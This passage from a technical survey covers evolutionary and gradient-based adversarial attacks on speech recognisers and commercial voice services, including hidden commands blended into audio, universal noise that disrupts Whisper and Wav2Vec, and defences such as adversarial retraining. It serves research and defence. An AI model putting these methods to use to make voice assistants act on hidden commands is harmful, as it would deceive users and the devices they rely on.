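In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by reading the probabilities from which DeepSpeech makes its transcript. For each of 50 frames a second, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol, ε. In the simplest decoding method, the software picks the most likely character in each frame, merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks. The sequence aabεεb becomes "abb", because the blanks between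 the two b's prevent them from being merged.

Many sequences, called *alignments*, produce the same text. The probability of a text p is the sum over all of them:

Pr(p) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i).

Here π ranges over the alignments that produce p, and y_i(π_i) is the probability of character π_i in frame i. The *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) loss is −log Pr(p). Developers train recognisers with it because it doesn't require anyone to mark where each letter occurs in a recording.

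An invented recording with only two frames shows why the loss helps an attacker. The target text is "a", and the network gives these probabilities:

| | a | b | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Frame 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Three alignments produce "a": aa, aε and εa. Their probabilities are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 0.38, giving a loss of 0.97. The blank is the most likely symbol in both frames, so the transcript is empty.

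Now a mutation raises the probability of "a" in the second frame to 0.44 and lowers the blank's probability to 0.46. The transcript is still empty, but the loss has fallen to 0.92. Because both candidates give the same transcript, a search can rank the second higher if it uses the loss, but not if it uses only the text.

### Momentum mutation and a change of method

Taori and colleagues used the negative of this loss as the fitness score. Their search starts with identical copies of the recording and picks parents from the best-scoring candidates. Each child takes about half its audio samples from each parent, and mutation then adds noise.

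The attack removes frequencies below 7 kHz from the noise to make it harder to hear. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can contain frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so the remaining noise lies between 7 and 8 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive.

The probability of mutation presents a dilemma. If it is low, two changes that help only in combination rarely occur close together, and the search gets stuck. If it is high, the search adds a lot of useless noise. *Momentum mutation* adjusts the probability after each generation:

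p_new = α · p_old + β / |s_new − s_old|.

In this formula, s is the best score in a generation, α controls how much of the old mutation probability carries over, and β controls how strongly a lack of progress raises the new one. With invented settings of α = 0.9 and β = 0.001, and a current mutation probability of 0.5%, the new probability is 0.55% if the best score has just changed by 1, but 5.45% if it has changed by only 0.02. The increase carries over into later generations, so mutations can accumulate until one combination helps.

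As printed, the formula divides by zero if the best score does not change. It also uses the absolute difference, so a sharp fall in the score counts as progress.

Random noise works poorly near the target, because only a few samples still need to change. Taori and colleagues switch methods once the transcript is within an *edit distance* of two from the target, meaning that at most two single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions separate them. From then on, the attack estimates the gradient of the loss by nudging one sample of the best candidate at a time. Doing this for every sample of a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per step, so the attack tests only 100 randomly chosen samples in each generation.

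### How close did the transcripts come?

Taori and colleagues tested the attack on 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. For each clip, the target phrase was two random words from the thousand most common in English. The transcript matched the target exactly for 22% of the clips within 1,000 generations and for 35% within 3,000, the maximum allowed. The average edit distance between transcript and target was 2.3 characters, or about 3.5 for the failures alone, since exact matches count as zero.

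The paper's headline figure is an average similarity of 89.25% between the final transcript and the target. This overstates the match because the formula divides the edit distance by the length of the original transcript rather than the target. Together with the average edit distance of 2.3 characters, the figure implies originals of about 21 characters. If a typical two-word target has ten characters, the same error gives a similarity of 77% relative to the target. On the same assumption, an empty transcript would score more than 50% by the paper's formula.

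Taori and colleagues argue that a transcription close to the target can still count as a success, since people and recognisers tolerate typing errors. That depends on the command, and an assistant that acts on exact phrases may ignore a misspelt one.

They also made DeepSpeech easier to fool. It normally uses *beam search*, which keeps the 500 most promising sequences at every step. Like Carlini and Wagner in their white-box attack, they switched it to *greedy decoding*, which follows only the most likely character.

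The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation r corresponds to a ratio of noise energy to speech energy of 1/r² − 1. For r = 0.946, this ratio is 0.117, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB. Du and colleagues cite a recording-industry guideline that the signal-to-noise ratio must be at least 20 dB for noise to be inaudible. Noise above 7 kHz is less obtrusive than noise at lower frequencies, but Taori and colleagues report no listening test that would show how noticeable the added noise was.

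The paper's title calls the attack black-box because it never computes the network's gradients. But to calculate the loss, the attacker still needs the probability of every character in every frame, the alphabet and the merging rule. A service that returns only text provides none of these, so grey-box is a more accurate term.

Other researchers soon got much better results from the same probabilities by estimating gradients from the start. *Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a method that raised the success rate on DeepSpeech from 35% to 98% with 66% fewer queries. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares seven attacks on 200 two-second clips. Taori and colleagues' attack and a particle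 swarm attack usually failed even after 300,000 queries. The paper's own attack, which uses a tree search to find the samples worth changing, succeeded for 98% of clips from one collection and 99% from the other.

The 2022 paper also suggests why random mutation does so badly. Only about 5% of the samples in a clip had a gradient at least 80% as large as the largest, and most had a gradient close to zero. A mutation that picks samples at random therefore adds most of its noise where it hardly affects the transcript.

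### Using only the transcript

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) use only the recogniser's transcript, not its probabilities, which makes their attack decision-based. They describe the attack by Taori and colleagues as grey-box "at best". They attacked DeepSpeech and a recogniser built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit.

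The search has two separate goals. The first is to keep the altered recording acoustically similar to the original, measured by the Euclidean distance between their spectral features (MFCCs). The second is to change the transcript, measured by edit distance. An untargeted attack aims to move the transcript as far as possible from the original, while a targeted attack aims to bring it close to the attacker's text.

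The recogniser's text output alone can guide an untargeted attack, because any changed letter counts as progress, but it gives a targeted attack much less guidance for the reasons described above.

The search begins with 100 copies of the recording, each with different random noise. It keeps the best 30 candidates in each generation and stops after 50 generations, or earlier if the set of best compromises stays the same twice in a row. Each pair of parents, p₁ and p₂, has three children:

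(p₁ + p₂)/2, (2p₁ + p₂)/3 and (p₁ + 2p₂)/3.

Crossover produces children that are weighted averages of two parent recordings. Averaging preserves the speech that the parents share but partly cancels their noise. If the two noises are unrelated and equally strong, the first child has half the noise energy of a parent. Mutation adds new noise by changing each sample with a probability of 0.5%.

Khare and colleagues tried two ways of choosing parents and survivors. The first, NSGA-II, uses ranks and crowding distances. The second, a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm called MOGA, ranks the candidates separately on each goal. It then pairs candidates with equal ranks, pairs high ranks with low ones, or draws parents at random with a preference for fitter ones.

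The table gives the average results for 100 Common Voice clips. Before the attack, DeepSpeech made 0.5 errors per clip and Kaldi made 1.0.

| Recogniser | Optimiser | Untargeted: word errors | Targeted: words away from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | MOGA | 5.4 | 2.14 |
| DeepSpeech | NSGA-II | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Kaldi | MOGA | 3.9 | 3.33 |
| Kaldi | NSGA-II | 4.68 | 3.33 |

The paper calls these figures word error rates, but they appear to be counts of wrong words. It gives a "rate" of about five or six between an original sentence and an unrelated target, which is roughly the number of words in a sentence, and it describes transcripts as a number of "words away" from their targets. The widely quoted rise in errors of up to 980% is the increase from 0.5 to 5.4 wrong words. If the sentences had about five words, DeepSpeech's true word error rate rose from about 10% to a little over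 100%, and Kaldi's from about 20% to 94%.

The untargeted attack corrupted most of the transcript. In one example, "the one you are blocking" became "the money of locking", which is four errors in five words. Khare and colleagues do not report how many errors random noise of the same strength would cause. The correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 12 to 14 dB, which is enough noise for that comparison to matter.

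The targeted results are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives average distances from the target of 1.0 word for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi, but its table gives a larger figure for each. The paper doesn't report how often the output matched the target exactly. In the published examples, one clip produced its exact target, "a cat", another produced "all of these shapes" instead of "all of these", and a third produced "I love" instead of "that I love you".

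Khare and colleagues also ran the attack by Taori and colleagues on the same clips and targets. Its transcripts differed from the targets by an average of 5.0 words, about as much as the transcript of an unaltered recording would, so the older attack achieved almost nothing in this test. This result fits poorly with the 2.3 wrong characters that Taori and colleagues originally reported. Longer targets may explain part of the gap, since the targets in this test ranged from two words to one word more than the original sentence.

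Twenty-seven listeners rated the altered recordings, and more than 80% needed little or no effort to understand them. When they tried to tell original clips from altered ones, they were right half the time, no better than guessing. When asked whether a clip sounded artificial or altered, 73% said it sounded natural and 27% heard ticks in the background.

The listeners averaged 1.5 word errors when they wrote down what they heard. This is far fewer than the recognisers made under untargeted attack, but three times as many as DeepSpeech made on the unaltered clips. Without human transcripts of the unaltered clips, it is impossible to tell how many of the listeners' errors came from the noise.

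Recordings evolved to fool one recogniser also worked to some extent on the other. Those evolved against DeepSpeech raised Kaldi's errors from 1.0 to 1.9 words, and those evolved against Kaldi raised DeepSpeech's from 0.5 to 3.6. Both increases were smaller than in a direct attack, and the same doubt about ordinary noise applies.

*Semi-black-box Attacks Against Speech Recognition Systems Using Adversarial Samples* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also used a genetic algorithm against Kaldi, aiming to produce transcripts of the attacker's choice. It reports a high success rate, but "semi-black-box" implies that the attacker has more than the transcript to work with.

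### Evolving noise on a surrogate

An attacker who sees only the final answer can also run the search on another model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) did this for spoken commands in *A Practical Black-Box Attack Against Autonomous Speech Recognition Model*, assuming that the attacker receives a word but no probabilities. They trained a surrogate model on the target's answers and created altered versions of their recordings to keep the number of queries small. They then ran differential evolution, the method used in the one-pixel attack, on the surrogate and submitted the results to the target.

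This fooled the target for more than 70% of clips when any wrong word counted as a success. The genetic attack that could read the target's probabilities had succeeded every time in the same kind of test, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much less effective an attack is without them. A genetic algorithm has no obvious advantage here, since attackers can compute gradients on a surrogate they trained themselves.

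### Noise that works at any moment

All these attacks assume that the noise lines up exactly with the speech. Someone who plays noise from a loudspeaker while another person talks can't control the timing that precisely. In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) found that the effect of noise from Alzantot and colleagues' method on the ten-word network faded rapidly with even a small time lag.

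They searched for noise that works at any lag. For every candidate, they added the noise to the speech at nine different lags of up to half a second in either direction and recorded the network's confidence in the correct word each time. The search minimises three quantities:

- f₁ is the average of those confidences.
- f₂ is their standard deviation.
- f₃ is the distance between the MFCCs of the altered and original speech.

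The standard deviation matters because an average can hide failures. Suppose one noise leaves the correct word with a confidence of 0.30 at all nine lags, while another leaves 0.10 at seven lags and 1.00 at two. Both average 0.30, but the second fails completely at two lags. Its standard deviation is 0.37 and the first's is zero, so the search can distinguish them.

Minimising the worst of the nine confidences would also expose the failures. Ishida and Ono rejected this because the worst confidence often stays the same while a candidate improves at other lags, so the search would miss small gains.

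Their algorithm, MOEA/D, divides the task into many single-goal problems, each with its own weights λ for the three quantities. Each problem minimises

max_i λ_i |f_i(x) − z_i|,

where z_i is the best value of f_i found so far. In effect, each set of weights looks for the candidate whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest, and together the sets cover a range of compromises between effectiveness and quietness. With 100 candidates, 2,000 generations and nine lags for each evaluation, a search could need up to 1.8 million queries.

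For six of the ten words, the search found noise that worked across the whole range of lags tested. Because the clips last one second, lags of up to half a second either way cover every possible timing if the noise plays in a loop. A delay of 0.7 seconds, for instance, is the same as starting 0.3 seconds early. An attacker could leave such noise playing in the background. For "left", the noise failed at some lags, including those between a quarter and just over a third of a second.

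The result is narrower than this scenario suggests. The attack only had to stop the recogniser from hearing the correct word, not make it hear a chosen one. Ishida and Ono simulated the lags on a computer, without a loudspeaker or microphone. They also evolved the noise for particular recordings, whereas an attacker in a room would not know in advance exactly how a person will say "down".

In a 2022 study, Wang and colleagues ran a related test on DeepSpeech. They shifted the whole altered recording in time, which changes where the recogniser cuts its frames, and added white noise to imitate a room. To prepare for this, they trained their attack on randomly shifted and noisy versions and kept its perturbation between 1 and 4 kHz, well below the band that Taori and colleagues had used. This made the adversarial recordings more robust but required more queries, and the transcripts still contained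 many errors when the shift and the noise were combined.

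## Does the search work on today's speech recognisers and commercial services?

In 2021 an evolutionary search made five commercial transcription services write out commands chosen by the attacker. It used up to 30,000 queries per recording and left noise that listeners could probably hear. Against Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, evolutionary searches have caused transcription errors but have not produced transcripts chosen by the attacker. The main tests used only the two smallest versions of Whisper, tiny and base.

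### What a commercial service returns

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied five commercial transcription services in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. Google and Microsoft returned a confidence score with the transcript, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the transcript. None returned the probability of every character in every frame, which Taori and colleagues had needed for their attack on DeepSpeech. A confidence score is a poor substitute because it estimates how likely the service's own transcript is to be correct, not how close the recording is to producing the attacker's transcript.

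Queries also cost money. An attacker who submits a five-second clip 30,000 times pays for about 42 hours of transcription to produce one adversarial recording. The provider may also replace the model at any time. When Zheng and colleagues tried an earlier attack on Microsoft's speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, all 400 targeted attempts failed. They suspect that Microsoft had upgraded the system.

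### Starting from the command

A search that sees only transcripts has almost nothing to guide it towards a chosen sentence. Occam, the attack that Zheng and colleagues designed, avoids this by working backwards, as decision-based attacks on images do. Its first candidate is a synthetic voice speaking the command, which the service already transcribes as the attacker wants. The search then moves this recording towards a harmless one, such as a song, and keeps only changes that leave the transcript intact. If x is the harmless recording, the search minimises

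loss(x̂) = ‖x̂ − x‖ if the service transcribes x̂ as the command, and ∞ otherwise.

The attacker can calculate a candidate's distance from the harmless recording without a query, and so needs the service only to check whether it still transcribes the candidate as the command. If a candidate is farther from the recording than the current best, the attacker can discard it without submitting it, because it is useless whatever its transcript.

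The main difficulty is the number of audio samples. For a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, the table that CMA-ES keeps of every pair of variables would have 6.4 billion entries. Occam therefore uses *cooperative co-evolution*, which divides the variables into groups and improves one group at a time while holding the others at their best values so far. With 100 groups of 800 samples, each table has 640,000 entries, for a total of 64 million.

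For example, suppose a recording has four samples, which the attack splits into two groups of two. The harmless recording is silent, (0, 0, 0, 0), and the current candidate is (8, 6, 4, 2), which the service transcribes as "open the door". The candidate's distance from silence is √120, or about 11.0. For the first group, the search proposes 6 and 5. The attack can't test two samples on their own, so it takes the other two from the current candidate and submits (6, 5, 4, 2). The transcript stays the same and the distance falls to 9.0, so the attack keeps the change. For the second group, the search proposes 1 and 1, and the attack submits (6, 5, 1, 1). The distance falls to 7.9, but the transcript changes, so the attack rejects the proposal.

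Dividing the recording into groups can separate samples that need to change together, so Occam regroups the samples during the search. It can put neighbouring samples together, mix them at random, or sort them by how widely the search is currently varying them, and it favours the groupings that have worked best. Within a group, it makes one child at a time from one parent, so like Square Attack it works on a single candidate instead of a population.

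Zheng and colleagues tested ten recordings on each service, with commands such as "turn off the light". They allowed 10,000 queries per recording on Google and 30,000 on the others. The table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (a higher ratio means quieter noise).

| Service | Occam | CMA-ES without groups | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15.33 | 6.11 | 6.52 |
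| Microsoft | 10.74 | 6.60 | 7.35 |
| Alibaba | 17.84 | 7.20 | 5.44 |
| Tencent | 16.70 | 9.14 | 6.06 |
| iFlytek | 11.22 | 6.50 | 6.47 |
| Average | 14.37 | 7.11 | 6.37 |

All three attacks had a success rate of 100%, but they can hardly fail, because they begin with a recording that already produces the command and never accept one that does not. A more useful measure is how much of the disturbance they can remove. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.37 dB, Occam's noise has 3.7% of the energy of the original sound, compared with 19% for CMA-ES without groups, so dividing the problem reduced the noise energy to about a fifth. None of the averages reaches 20 dB, the recording-industry guideline for inaudible noise. In a listening study by Zheng and colleagues, people noticed or even recognised the hidden command more easily when the ratio was lower.

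Zheng and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES beats differential evolution because it learns how samples depend on each other. But their paper also allows keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which would discard that information. When the samples were not split into groups, CMA-ES was less than 1 dB better than differential evolution on average, and it was worse on two of the services.

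An attacker with less money could use a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues tested Devil's Whisper, an earlier attack that uses one and needs about 1,500 queries. It succeeded on 27 of 50 recordings, with an average ratio of 9.23 dB. They had to leave out one of its steps on the three services that return no confidence score, so it might have done better if those scores had been available.

### Changing how the words are spoken

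Added noise always leaves something to hear or detect. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead changed the *prosody* of the speech (its pitch, loudness and timing). People vary these all the time. In three recordings of the question "will you tell me why", "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in an angry voice, 186 in a happy one and 225 in a sad one.

SMACK resynthesises the recording with a generative speech model, using a list of numbers to set the prosody. A genetic algorithm searches for a list that makes the attack work. Longer sentences need longer lists, so the algorithm's mutations can insert or delete entries as well as change them. A second stage refines the list by estimating gradients from further queries.

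When SMACK attacks a speech recogniser, it receives only the transcript. To get a more graded signal, it compares the sounds of the transcript with those of the target. If the target is "light", a transcript of "night" is one sound away, while "chair" shares no sounds with it.

Yu and colleagues report that their attack, SMACK, had an average success rate of 84.9% at making five speech recognisers produce a transcript chosen by the attacker. Only some of the five were commercial products, so the average is not a success rate for commercial services. In a study with 168 people, most found SMACK's recordings more natural than those from two attacks that add noise.

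Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, also let a speech synthesiser produce the audio, but they change the individual sounds of the words. Their tool, GATAS, is meant for testing recognisers, and it accepts any wrong transcript. The synthesiser represents each *phoneme*, or basic speech sound, by 512 numbers. GATAS mixes these numbers with random ones:

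h′ = (1 − κ)h + κn.

Here h is the normal representation of a phoneme, n is noise with similar statistics, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The search evolves only the weights, one for each phoneme, so a sentence with 30 phonemes has 30 variables, compared with 32,000 samples in a two-second recording of it.

The search ranks candidates as NSGA-II does, with two goals. The first is to reduce the share of content words that remain in the transcript. In one of the paper's examples, Whisper transcribed "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". The transcript kept two of the four content words, "costs" and "eggs", so the share was 0.5. The second goal is to keep the sound close to the unaltered synthetic speech, as measured by a standard formula for telephone quality. The search stops early if at least half the content words are gone and the quality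 is still fairly good.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on Whisper tiny with 100 Harvard sentences, short sentences engineers use to test how well speech can be understood. For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm on the waveform, with the same goals and stopping rule. This version mixed the recording with random noise. They also ran SMACK and PGD, which had access to Whisper's gradients. Ten listeners gave ten clips from each method two ratings from 1 to 5, one for sound quality and one for how coherent and meaningful the speech was.

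| Method | Transcripts changed | Average queries | Average seconds | Sound quality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | – | – | – | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| GATAS | 98% | 5,067 | 222 | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| Same search on the waveform | 99% | 7,039 | 362 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| SMACK | 100% | 300 | 224 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| PGD | 100% | 200 | 16 | 3.73 | 3.98 |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence here of how much the choice of search space matters. Both searches nearly always changed the transcript, but the waveform search did so by distorting the recording so badly that listeners could make little sense of it. The waveform search changed about 70% of the characters in the transcript, compared with 5% for GATAS.

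Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that changing a transcript's meaning by altering the waveform requires damaging the sound. Their own PGD result contradicts this, because PGD also alters the waveform and its clips kept their meaning at least as well as those of GATAS. Small, effective changes to the waveform do exist, but a search that uses only transcripts has trouble finding them, at least when it can only mix in random noise.

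The comparison with SMACK is less fair, because GATAS could use up to 10,000 queries and SMACK had 300. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also had to adapt SMACK, because its designers had built it to make older recognisers output chosen transcripts. This may explain why its clips sounded so bad here when most listeners in the 2023 study had found them natural.

The 98% success rate for GATAS also needs careful interpretation, because any change in the transcript counts as a success, even "Heiks" for "hikes". A more basic problem is that GATAS alters the speech sounds themselves. If it changes "light" until the word sounds like "night", a recogniser that writes "night" has made no mistake. The listeners rated how meaningful the speech was but did not write down what they heard, so the test can't separate such cases from true errors.

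### One noise for many recordings

The attacks described so far require preparing each recording separately, which is impossible if the attacker does not know what someone is about to say. In a *universal* attack, the attacker looks for one sound that disturbs any recording. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, presented by Reif, Bonasera and colleagues in October 2025, used a genetic algorithm to search for such a sound. The team, mostly from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), was concerned about marine radio, where software can transcribe emergency calls.

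Each candidate δ is a four-second pattern of short noise bursts, which the attack repeats or cuts to fit the recording. The search adds the pattern to several training recordings x₁, x₂ and so on, and calculates the fitness as

Σ_i [CER(x_i + δ) − λ · max(0, M(δ) − α·M(x_i))].

CER is the character error rate, the equivalent of the word error rate counted in characters. M is the average energy of a sound across the Mel frequency bands, and α is the noise energy allowed without a penalty, as a share of the speech's energy. With 100 candidates, 30 generations and ten training recordings, a search needs about 30,000 queries. The attacker can then use the noise on new recordings without further queries.

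The main target was Wav2Vec 2.0, an open speech model from 2020. It had a word error rate of 7.1% on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Reif and colleagues counted the attack on a recording as successful if it produced a word error rate above 20%.

| Noise energy allowed (α) | Average word error rate | Success rate, best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 40.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.2% | 73.5% |
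| 0.5 | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 92.6% |

This noise is loud. If Mel energy tracks ordinary sound energy, α = 0.5 allows a signal-to-noise ratio as low as about 3 dB. Nineteen volunteers still understood most of the clips with little effort and made far fewer transcription errors than Wav2Vec 2.0. They could hear the noise, but Reif and colleagues argue that it would attract less attention on a marine radio, where people expect static.

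Random bursts barely raised the error rate, which suggests that the search had found a specific pattern. However, the random bursts came from the same distribution as the first generation, while later mutations could add bursts with other lengths and volumes. The evolved noise may therefore have been louder, and the study does not separate the effect of its pattern from that of its volume.

Noise evolved on a single recording also worked on others, with an average word error rate of 39.5%. The average rose to 50.5% with ten training recordings but was only 45.0% with 100. Training on two, five or ten recordings gave better average results than training on one. Reif and colleagues say that one recording worked better than a few, which is true of the best runs but not of the averages. The attack also did better on 30 synthetic emergency messages, which resemble each other far more than audiobook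 passages do.

Whisper base was much harder to disturb. The fitness rose slowly and sometimes fell, because Whisper could give different transcripts of the same recording, so a pattern that did well in one generation might do badly in the next. Reif and colleagues call a black-box search against such a robust model "flawed by design". Part of this problem comes from how they ran Whisper. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues set its temperature to zero, which made the output practically repeatable, but an attacker can't count on a commercial service to use that setting.

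Noise evolved on Wav2Vec 2.0 caused more errors in Whisper, on average, than noise evolved on Whisper itself. Wav2Vec 2.0 reacts to small changes, so it guides the search better. But the most damaging individual patterns came from searches on Whisper.

This suggests attacking a weaker surrogate first, but later evidence is less encouraging. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four transfer attacks, one of them universal, on Whisper small, using surrogates that included a Wav2Vec 2.0-type model. The attacks raised Whisper's word error rate, which was about 4% on clean speech, by an average of only 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points. The paper attributes this to architectural differences between Whisper and the surrogates. The larger Whisper model may also have contributed, as may the volume of the noise, since the DLR noise was easy to hear.

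Attackers who have the model's gradients can do far more. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces a special end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) used gradients to design a 0.64-second sound that makes this marker come first, so the transcript is empty. They made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and played it before recordings that were not used to design it. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty, depending on the model, while a random sound of the same length produced no empty transcripts. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the recordings on which it failed averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others.

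Such a sound seems to work only on the model it was made for. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) made one for the English-only version of Whisper small. It silenced 94.8% of recordings on that model but none on Whisper tiny. A sound made for tiny silenced 80.4% of recordings on tiny and none on small. Whisper's weights are public, so an attacker who knows which unmodified Whisper model a service runs can compute the gradients. Against an unknown or retrained model, the attacker would have to rely on queries instead.

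### From a file to a loudspeaker

Occam, GATAS and the DLR attack altered audio files and passed them straight to the recogniser. The DLR test therefore doesn't show whether the noise bursts would survive radio transmission.

For voice assistants, Zheng and colleagues built a second attack that needs no queries. It blends a command into music using gradients on a surrogate model rather than an evolutionary search. They played the results from a small loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from the device in a quiet laboratory, and counted a success if the device obeyed within three attempts. The attack worked in 26 of 50 cases across Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, Amazon Echo and iFlytek. Simply playing the spoken command over the music worked in ten.

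The blended commands were hard for people to understand. Thirty-seven volunteers listened to the successful clips and recognised most of the command after one hearing in about 6% of cases, compared with 84 to 88% when the command was simply mixed with the music. However, they heard someone talking in about 29% of the blended clips.

SMACK is the only evolutionary attack in this section that was also tested over the air, and it worked at several distances and noise levels. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the changes it makes, such as a longer vowel or a higher pitch, which extend over thousands of samples and do not depend on the exact value of any one.

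Tests that play audio through a speaker need repetition because no two playbacks are identical. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), the experimenters played each adversarial clip ten times through a portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop's microphone. They counted a success only if the transcript matched the chosen text exactly. To prepare the clips, they simulated the equipment's frequency response, room echoes and small time shifts. An evolutionary search could use the same simulations but would have to submit several versions of every candidate.

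### Small models and old services

The evidence on chosen transcripts comes mostly from older systems, and the evidence on newer ones comes mostly from small models.

| Study | Recognisers | Method | Intended result | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Occam | Five commercial services, 2021 | Evolution | Chosen command | File |
| Yu and colleagues, SMACK | Five recognisers, some commercial, 2023 | Evolution, then estimated gradients | Chosen transcript | File and loudspeaker |
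| Reif and colleagues | Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper base | Evolution | Any errors | File |
| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, GATAS | Whisper tiny | Evolution | Any errors | File |
| Raina and colleagues | Whisper tiny to medium | Gradients | Empty transcript | File |

None of these studies includes Whisper's large or turbo versions. Wong and Shen describe those versions as more robust than the small ones and warn that their findings may not apply to them. Size gave little protection against an attacker who could use the model's gradients, since the sound designed by Raina and colleagues still silenced 97.8% of recordings on the multilingual medium model. Size may help more against an evolutionary search, which is guided only by the mistakes it can provoke. If a larger model makes fewer mistakes, the search would have less information to guide it, as already happened with Whisper base.

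## Which defences hold against the search?

Retraining a model on the examples an evolutionary search found usually makes the same search fail more often, and sometimes stops it completely. It protects much less against other attacks. A credit model trained against a gradient attack can remain vulnerable to evolutionary search, and a speech recogniser trained to ignore added noise can still fail when an attacker alters the voice itself.

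### Retraining the bank's forest

*Adversarial training* means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ghamizi and colleagues tried it on the bank's overdraft model, a random forest. They took 4,000 altered requests that the model had wrongly approved, labelled them as rejections, and retrained the model with them. They then ran their attack, CoEvA2, on 4,000 rejected requests not used in the retraining. Its success rate fell from 8.45% to zero.

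The attack failed in all 4,000 attempts, so its true success rate is very probably below 0.1%. That figure applies only to this attack with one set of weights and one limit on its running time. Ghamizi and colleagues note that a larger search budget might produce some successes.

An attack that asks for less money might also do better against the retrained forest. The 4,000 training examples came from only about 340 original requests, and the successful searches had raised the amount to the bank's maximum, so the forest may have learned little more than to reject requests for that amount. CoEvA2 would then keep failing, because its fitness formula pushes every candidate towards the maximum, but a request for 5,000 currency units might still be approved. The study did not test this.

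It also does not report how accurate the retrained forest was on ordinary requests. A forest that rejected far more customers would also stop the attack, but the bank would not want it. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest running the old and retrained forests side by side. If the old one approves a request and the retrained one rejects it, the bank should treat the request as a likely attack. Otherwise, the bank should follow the old forest's decision.

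### Retraining on Lending Club loans

In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues retrained a neural network and a random forest on examples that MoEvA2 had evolved from the training data. For each original loan, they kept the altered version that the model misclassified most confidently. They then attacked new loans with a distance limit of 0.2, four times the limit of 0.05 used to make the training examples. They also tested a second defence, *constraint augmentation*, which adds new fields and rules to the data. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate in per cent.

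| Defence | LCLD, network | LCLD, forest | Malware, forest | Phishing, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.48 | 41.51 | 39.30 | 31.89 |
| Retraining | 85.20 | 3.90 | 37.69 | 22.14 |
| Constraint augmentation | 80.43 | 19.73 | 28.52 | 20.99 |
| Both | 77.43 | 0.77 | 28.98 | 15.94 |

Retraining stopped almost all of the search's attacks on the LCLD forest, but it mainly slowed the attack on the network. MoEvA2 needed about 12 generations to fool the original network on 84% of loans and about 100 to do the same to a defended one. Retraining hardly helped the malware forest, so the good result on LCLD does not apply to forests in general.

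The choice of training examples mattered too. Simonetto and colleagues retrained the LCLD network on examples from C-PGD, their gradient attack, but MoEvA2 still succeeded for 94.90% of loans. The benefit of retraining was largest in the early generations and shrank as the search continued.

The retrained forest's 3.90% may make it look more robust than it is, because the researchers attacked it only by direct search. On the same kind of loans, examples transferred from a neural network later did much more damage to undefended forests than direct search did. A transfer attack on the retrained forest would have been a harder test.

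### A field that the attacker must keep consistent

Constraint augmentation gives the attacker more rules to satisfy. Simonetto and colleagues choose two fields, f₁ and f₂, and add a yes/no field

f_e = (mean of f₁ ≤ x₁) ⊕ (mean of f₂ ≤ x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the applicant's values and ⊕ is the *exclusive or*. The result is 1 if exactly one of the two tests is true, and 0 otherwise. The new rule is that f_e must always match this formula.

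Suppose the average loan is 15,000 dollars and the average income is 75,000. An applicant with an income of 60,000 dollars asks for 16,000.

| Record | Loan at or above average? | Income at or above average? | Correct value of f_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 1 |
| Loan cut to 14,000 | No | No | 0 |
| Loan cut to 14,000, income raised to 80,000 | No | Yes | 1 |

If the attacker cuts the loan and leaves f_e at 1, the record breaks the new rule and gets a penalty of 1. To satisfy the rule, the attacker must either change f_e to 0 or also move the income across its average. The researchers chose the exclusive or because it has no useful gradient. C-PGD's success rate on LCLD fell from 9.85% to zero.

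The defence paired only the most important mutable features, to limit the number of new fields. On the most natural reading of its formula, LCLD's 47 fields allow five such features and therefore ten pairs. Each feature appears in four pairs, so moving one feature across its average changes four of the added fields.

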